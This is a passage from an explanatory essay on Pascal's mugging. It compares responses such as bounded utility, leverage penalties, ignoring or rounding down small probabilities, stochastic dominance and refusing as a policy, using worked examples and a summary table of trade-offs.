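Mennen accepts this, but considers a world with N² copies, in which N genuine muggers each control the fates of N copies. The possibility of that world is a reason to pay. A possible world with N² copies and only liars is a reason to refuse, one with N³ copies and N² genuine muggers is a reason to pay, and so on. Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. If utility is linear in lives and nothing keeps the expected population finite, neither paying nor refusing has the higher expected utility. Mennen therefore also rejects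 the view that people with linear utility should pay.

Yudkowsky's combined penalty might avoid this. He imagines that each universe has a limited amount of reality divided among its inhabitants, though he admits he is confused about what this means. Mennen points out that if importance works this way, utility is bounded after all. Someone whose share of the total is 10^-100 can't meet a mugger who controls more than 10^100 times her share. Mennen sees no strong reason to believe in such a total, and thinks it would be odd to care more about one part of the universe than another if the difference weren't real.

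One could be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken without relying on these explanations. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* describes this "dogmatic" response as the most promising justification for refusing him, given the paradox of the devil's tickets. But it concedes that an agent whose probabilities fall as the stakes rise may still take some long shots.

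### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach is to accept whatever probability the mugger's promise deserves, then ignore it because it is so small. In *probabilities small enough to ignore*, Kaj Sotala bases this on the usual justification for maximising expected value, which is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Suppose someone offers you deals with a 10^-21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. If you accepted one every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals. Gains and losses still wouldn't average out, because the chance that none of the deals would pay off is 99.9999999998 per cent.

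Sotala suggests ignoring an outcome if you would expect it to happen less than once in a lifetime of such deals. He illustrates this with an agent who has 1,000 units of time:

- Action A takes one unit, has an expected utility of 2 and pays off a third of the time. She can expect 333 successes, so she counts it in full, and repeating it is worth 2,000.
- Action B takes three units, has an astronomical expected utility and pays off once in 10^14 attempts. She can expect far less than one success, so she counts it as zero.
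- Action C takes five units, has an expected utility of 20 and pays off once in 100 attempts. She can expect two successes, and repeating it is worth 4,000.

She therefore repeats C. If she had only 400 units of time, she would expect less than one success from C and should choose A. Sotala finds it reasonable for people who expect to die soon to take less interest in long shots.

He admits that a threshold of one expected occurrence is too high, because many people would then have no reason to wear a seat belt. A lower threshold would fix this, but commenters found problems that remain at any level. For example, with a threshold of one, you should ignore a sufficiently terrible event if you expect it slightly less than once in a lifetime, but devote your life to preventing it if you expect it slightly more than once. Phasing in the concern doesn't help much when the event is bad enough,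 because even a small fraction of an enormous harm outweighs everything else.

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith defend ignoring small probabilities on other grounds, which Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes. Monton argues that because we live only once, we have good reason to avoid choices that will very probably make our lives go badly, even if they maximise expected utility. He would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game, and from this he works out that his own threshold is between 1/2^50 and 1/2^51, or very roughly one in two quadrillion. He could therefore ignore the promise made by Bostrom's mugger, which has a probability of 10^-16, and refuse to hand over his wallet.

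Smith compares decision theory to carpentry. A plan may call for a board 10.5 centimetres wide, but a board that is two millimetres off will do just as well. He thinks every practical standard has some tolerance like this, so for any decision there must be some probability low enough to neglect. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, doubts that the comparison settles much. A carpenter can explain why two millimetres make no difference to the building, but critics of ignoring small probabilities think those probabilities do affect how good our decisions are.

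### Dividing a risk

The most damaging objection is that a serious risk can consist entirely of negligible ones, as with the million self-driving cars. One commenter on Sotala's post imagines an unhealthy diet that raises your risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. Each increase is small enough to ignore, but together they give you one extra disease on average. You could treat them all as a single risk of illness, but then your choice of diet would depend on how you classify diseases.

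Rethink Priorities describes a similar case, from Richard Yetter Chappell, that involves many people. An asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless someone diverts it. A billion people can each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is about 63 per cent. If they all ignore probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires.

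An agent with bounded utility does better here. Suppose her utility from saving n lives is 1 − e^(−n/K), where K is ten billion. Saving eight billion people then has a utility of about 0.55, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth about as much as saving 5.5 lives. At $5,000 a life, she would pay up to $27,500 to fire a missile. An agent with linear utility would pay up to $40,000.

Ignoring small probabilities also makes it hard to choose between long shots. An agent might be offered two free missile launchers, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and one with half that chance. If she ignores both chances, she has no reason to prefer the better launcher. She could use the original probabilities to compare the launchers, but then she would have to explain why those probabilities don't also count when she decides whether to fire.

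A threshold also doesn't protect her from long shots just above it. If her threshold is one in a quadrillion and she values years of life linearly, she accepts about 34,500 of the devil's exchanges, which leave her almost certain to die that night. She then refuses every further exchange, however good. By comparison, the bounded agent with K at ten billion years stopped after eleven exchanges.

### When the evidence cannot resolve a probability

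Rethink Priorities thinks these objections count mainly against ignoring tiny probabilities that are well understood, such as that of a hundred heads in a row. The tiny probability that a stranger has magical powers is different because it reflects our ignorance about what the world is like. Rethink Priorities therefore defends rounding a probability down to zero when we can't distinguish it from zero on the evidence.

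It compares evidence to a ruler. If a ruler has marks only at each centimetre, you may be able to tell that a board is about 10.5 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a weather forecaster might distinguish a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but not 11 per cent from 12. The threshold for rounding down then depends on how finely the evidence can distinguish probabilities, so it is less arbitrary than a fixed number. But how sure you must be that the evidence can't support a finer distinction is still somewhat arbitrary.

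For example, suppose a mugger asks for your wallet and promises you a billion dollars. If you refuse, a second mugger might come along and promise two billion. To maximise expected value, you may need to know whether the probability of meeting a genuine second mugger is above or below one in two billion. If you can tell from your evidence only that it is between zero and one in 900 million, you can't work out which choice is better. Monton argues that we should ignore possibilities when tiny changes to the probabilities we assign them could reverse a major decision.

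On this view, you should still fire a missile with a known one-in-a-billion chance of diverting the asteroid. But suppose you know only that the chance is between zero and one in 900 million. Rethink Priorities admits that this case casts the most doubt on rounding down, since treating the chance as zero seems reckless. Its best answer is that you may choose for practical reasons among the probabilities that fit the evidence. Wasting a missile is much less serious than letting everyone die, so you should act on one of the higher figures.

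The same reasoning could justify paying the mugger, since wrongly refusing a genuine offer is far worse than wasting five dollars. To distinguish the cases, Rethink Priorities suggests that rounding down is more acceptable when serious mistakes are possible in every direction. Terrorists might, for instance, steal a missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards Earth. Paying the mugger, too, might cause a disaster as easily as prevent one. But if the evidence favours the mugger's account even slightly, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's original post thought it did, an agent with linear utility has to explain why she may ignore that difference.

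### Uncertainty about everything else

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a theory that doesn't need a threshold. On his view, rationality requires you to choose one option over another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, as the long shot did in the Indus Valley case. If neither option dominates, you may choose either.

This would require very little of someone who knew how much value the rest of the universe contained. She could save one person for certain rather than take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a billion, because the certain rescue gives her a better chance of saving at least one. But nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains, and Tarsney shows that wide uncertainty about it makes dominance much more common. The option with the higher expected value then dominates in most ordinary choices, but not every long shot with a higher expected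 value does.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for the background follow the Cauchy distribution from the Indus Valley example, with half of the probability within s lives of the centre. She can either save k lives for certain, where k is much smaller than s, or take a chance p of saving some vast number. If that number is large enough, the long shot dominates when p is above about 0.72 × k/s.

If s is a billion, the long shot dominates saving 1,000 people when its probability is above about 7 × 10^-7. For five dollars, the threshold is about 7 × 10^-13, so she may either pay or refuse a mugger whose promise has a probability of 10^-18. Wider uncertainty about the rest of the universe lowers these thresholds, so she can refuse fewer muggers. If s is 10^15, the threshold for five dollars is 7 × 10^-19, and she has to pay this mugger if he promises enough.

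Allowing her so many choices has its own dangers. She may give the mugger five dollars for his promise and then sell it back for four, since neither exchange gives her a dominated option. She ends up a dollar poorer and gets nothing in return. And when she has something very large to lose, she may be almost as cautious as she likes. If s is a billion and a trillion lives are secure, she may refuse a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number.

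### Refusing as a policy

One contributor to the online discussions argues that we should refuse Pascal's mugger in the alley but pay him once he has opened the sky. Real muggers carry guns because people hand over money to someone with a gun. If people also paid muggers who pointed bananas at them, muggers would carry bananas. Similarly, an agent who pays because of a story alone attracts liars. A being that can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so paying him doesn't encourage anyone else.

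This fits what many people say they would do, and it doesn't require absurdly low probabilities. But a commenter objected that without a bound or a leverage penalty, the cost of attracting liars is far too small to matter. Suppose the agent's policy of paying attracts one liar a day for 50 years. She loses about $91,000, which could have saved about 18 lives. If there is a 10^-18 chance that at least one of these muggers is genuine, a promise of more than about 2 × 10^19 lives outweighs the loss.

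The contributor answered that other agents in other worlds reason in similar ways, so a decision to refuse also has enormous effects elsewhere. The agent would then have to compare two astronomical and highly speculative quantities, and nothing ensures that refusing would be the better choice.

The policy works much better for an agent whose utility is already bounded. If K is 10^17, a 10^-18 chance of the best possible outcome is worth a tenth of a life to her, or $500, so she would give five dollars to a single mugger but wouldn't adopt a policy that costs her $91,000.

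### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Worst case | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | She refuses a 0.1 per cent risk to a large population, however great the prize | The idea that each extra life counts equally in a gamble |
| Leverage penalty | She rejects well-supported physics because it implies a vast future | The idea that the stakes have no bearing on what is true |
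| Ignoring small probabilities | Nobody fires a missile at the asteroid | Independence |
| Rounding down unresolved probabilities | She ignores a real danger because she can't measure it | Independence, where the evidence is poor |
| Stochastic dominance alone | She swaps five dollars for a promise, and the promise for four dollars | Completeness |
| Refusing as a policy | She pays anyway if the promise is large enough | The idea that she should judge each offer separately |

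An agent who ignores small probabilities violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because she prefers saving a million people to saving one but is indifferent between a 10^-18 chance of each. Bounded utility satisfies all four conditions. So does a leverage penalty, which changes the agent's beliefs but not how she chooses. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* argues that if we dislike the resulting choices, we should change the utilities instead, because probabilities are supposed to match the world, whereas a utility function exists to represent our preferences. But Hanson offers a reason for his penalty that doesn't depend on disliking the choices.

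Two further choices help show which approach fits a person's preferences. Suppose a well-tested machine costs five dollars to run and has exactly a 10^-18 chance of saving as many lives as you like. You can't justify refusing to run it by citing doubts about a stranger, the risk of encouraging liars, the leverage penalty, or poor evidence. You would need a bound on utility or a fixed probability threshold, though Tarsney's theory may also permit you to refuse.

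Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of a cent and has a 10^-16 chance of saving everyone alive. Someone with Monton's threshold would turn it down however little it cost. The bounded agent with K at ten billion values it at about a quarter of a cent, so she takes it, although she would refuse to run the machine.
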